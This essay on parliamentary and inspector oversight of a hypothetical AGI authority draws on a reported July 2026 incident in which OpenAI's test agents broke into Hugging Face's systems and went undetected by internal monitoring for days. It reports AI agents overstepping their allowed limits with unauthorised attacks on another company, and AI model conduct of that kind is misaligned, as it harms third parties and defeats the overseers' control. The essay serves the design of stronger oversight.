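In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The attack began in earnest on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents had done it, and said so publicly the next day (dates from Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

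Suppose an AGI authority's agents had done the same thing on the same dates, and the authority answered to a parliament under the terms of the ECB's 2013 agreement. The table shows when each clause could have been useful. The time limits in the last column are only illustrations.

| Clause | When it would have applied | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary hearings a year | 15 July and 5 November, if the dates matched the ECB's in 2025 | An extra hearing within ten days of a serious incident |
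| Written answers within five weeks | By 25 August, for a question sent on 21 July | A short answer in three days and a full one in five weeks |
| Special confidential meetings | On any date both sides accepted | A meeting within 48 hours, with a sealed record |
| Record of proceedings | Probably in the autumn, if it came quarterly | Immediate access for an inspector |
| Reply to a request to remove the head | By 18 August, from the authority itself | A decision by an outside body |
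| Help with parliamentary inquiries | After parliament had set one up | The same, with a duty to preserve all records |

The hearings would have come at the wrong times. At the hearing on 15 July, two days after the attack peaked, the authority's head could have told the committee in good faith that testing was going well. The next ordinary hearing would have been about fifteen weeks after the public learned who was responsible. The committee could have invited the head to an extra session in between, but the agreement sets no deadline for one.

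Five weeks is a reasonable time for explaining causes. An answer to a question sent on 21 July would have been due one day before OpenAI published its own 37-page report. But parliament needs to know within days whether other tests with the same weakness are still running.

A special confidential meeting could happen much sooner if the authority wanted it to, and the head could discuss security problems that others might exploit. The main drawback is the ban on minutes. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI had evidence that its own agents were the attackers. If the authority's head had briefed the committee's leaders on both dates, the two accounts would have been completely different, though both honest. Without a record, nobody could later tell an honest mistake from a lie. A sealed recording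 that only an inquiry could open would keep the briefing secret and preserve the evidence.

The agreement also doesn't permanently require the ECB to report incidents before anybody asks. It came close for the months before the ECB took over supervision, when the ECB's quarterly progress reports had to cover "any events of concern". An AGI operator would need a permanent duty to report within hours of its staff suspecting an incident. If the time limit started only once they were certain, they would have a reason to investigate slowly.

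Even that rule would not have helped before the authority knew it had a problem. The internal monitoring alert that led to OpenAI's discovery came on 19 July, six days after the attack peaked, and the victim knew about the attack before OpenAI did. An outside inspector could accept reports from victims and compare them with the operator's records, which might have identified the agents sooner. It might also have failed, because the warning signs predated the attack. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on the company's findings, dates the start of the behaviour to more than two months before the incident. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

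The clauses on records and inquiries would be most useful after an incident. A record of proceedings could show whether the authority's leaders had discussed the warning signs in May. If they had not, an inquiry could investigate why nobody told them. The inquiry could also choose which period to examine. The outside research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Forlini reports that OpenAI's own document covered the earlier events and the days that followed, so the company gave the only full account of why it took so long to notice.

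None of these clauses would have allowed parliament to stop the tests. Withholding that power makes sense in bank supervision, where politicians might use it to protect a bank. But when an authority's own agents are attacking somebody, an outsider must be able to halt them without waiting for the managers who started the test.

### Objections to the four designs

The incident is the clearest argument against lighter oversight of operations. Parliament would have strong rights to ask how the authority licensed other companies, but much weaker rights to ask about an attack by the authority's own agents. The main defence of this design is still that closer oversight could cause leaks, but the incident weakens that defence. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts of its agents' actions and reasoning, and outsiders can learn a lot from such records without receiving the models.

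A single strict track would avoid one of the ECB's problems, since managers could not refer a question to a colleague who answered under different rules. But it would rely heavily on parliament. The Joint Committee had a duty to oversee the AEC, but it also wanted the breeder reactor and faster licences. Better access to files might not have made it more sceptical. Parliaments in countries that expected to profit from AGI could have the same problem. Elected overseers can change their minds when voters do, as Congress did by 1974, but Congress took years to act, and a parliament could realise too late that it had been too trusting.

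An outside inspector could act faster, and governments could add one without dividing the authority. They would have to keep the inspector from depending on the authority for computers, information and future jobs. The NRC was a separate agency and still relied on the industry's records, so an inspector with an office inside the authority would be at even greater risk of becoming dependent. Giving the inspector a separate budget, technical staff of its own and direct access to monitoring data would reduce that risk but not remove it.

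The power to stop a test should also belong to one named person. President Carter's commission doubted that the NRC's five commissioners were suited to managing an emergency, and recommended a single administrator instead. A pause could expire after a few days unless a panel confirmed it, so that an inspector could not block useful work indefinitely.

An inspector who watches only the operating arm leaves another conflict of interest in place, because the authority would still decide whether its competitors could train their models. It might reject a competitor's application because the model was dangerous or because it would sell well. The inspector could review those decisions too, but would then be doing much of a separate regulator's job.

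Splitting the authority into an operator and a regulator would deal with that conflict directly. The most serious objection is that few people know how to test the most advanced AI systems, and a split would divide them. The operator would probably attract the best of them, because it could offer larger computers and more interesting work. When the US Atomic Energy Commission broke up, about 6,300 of its employees went to the Energy Research and Development Administration and fewer than 2,000 to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A regulator that lacked expertise would have to rely on what the operator told it, so it would have little independence in practice.

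Money was a smaller problem. The Senate Committee on Government Operations expected the whole reorganisation to add about $4 million a year in costs, compared with a planned operating budget of $125.4 million for the regulator alone. The committee dealt with the shortage of experts by giving the regulator its own research managers and letting them use the developer's laboratories. An AI regulator could similarly have its own testers and a guaranteed share of the operator's computing power. The testers would need to be able to work without the operator choosing the tests or seeing the results first.

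Two separate bodies would still duplicate some work, and in an emergency they might lose time arguing about who was in charge. But a combined authority also needs people who can check its work and are free to disagree with it. If there are too few experts to staff both an operator and a competent regulator, merging the two does not create more experts, and it makes it easier to move them from safety to development, as the AEC moved money for its safety research.
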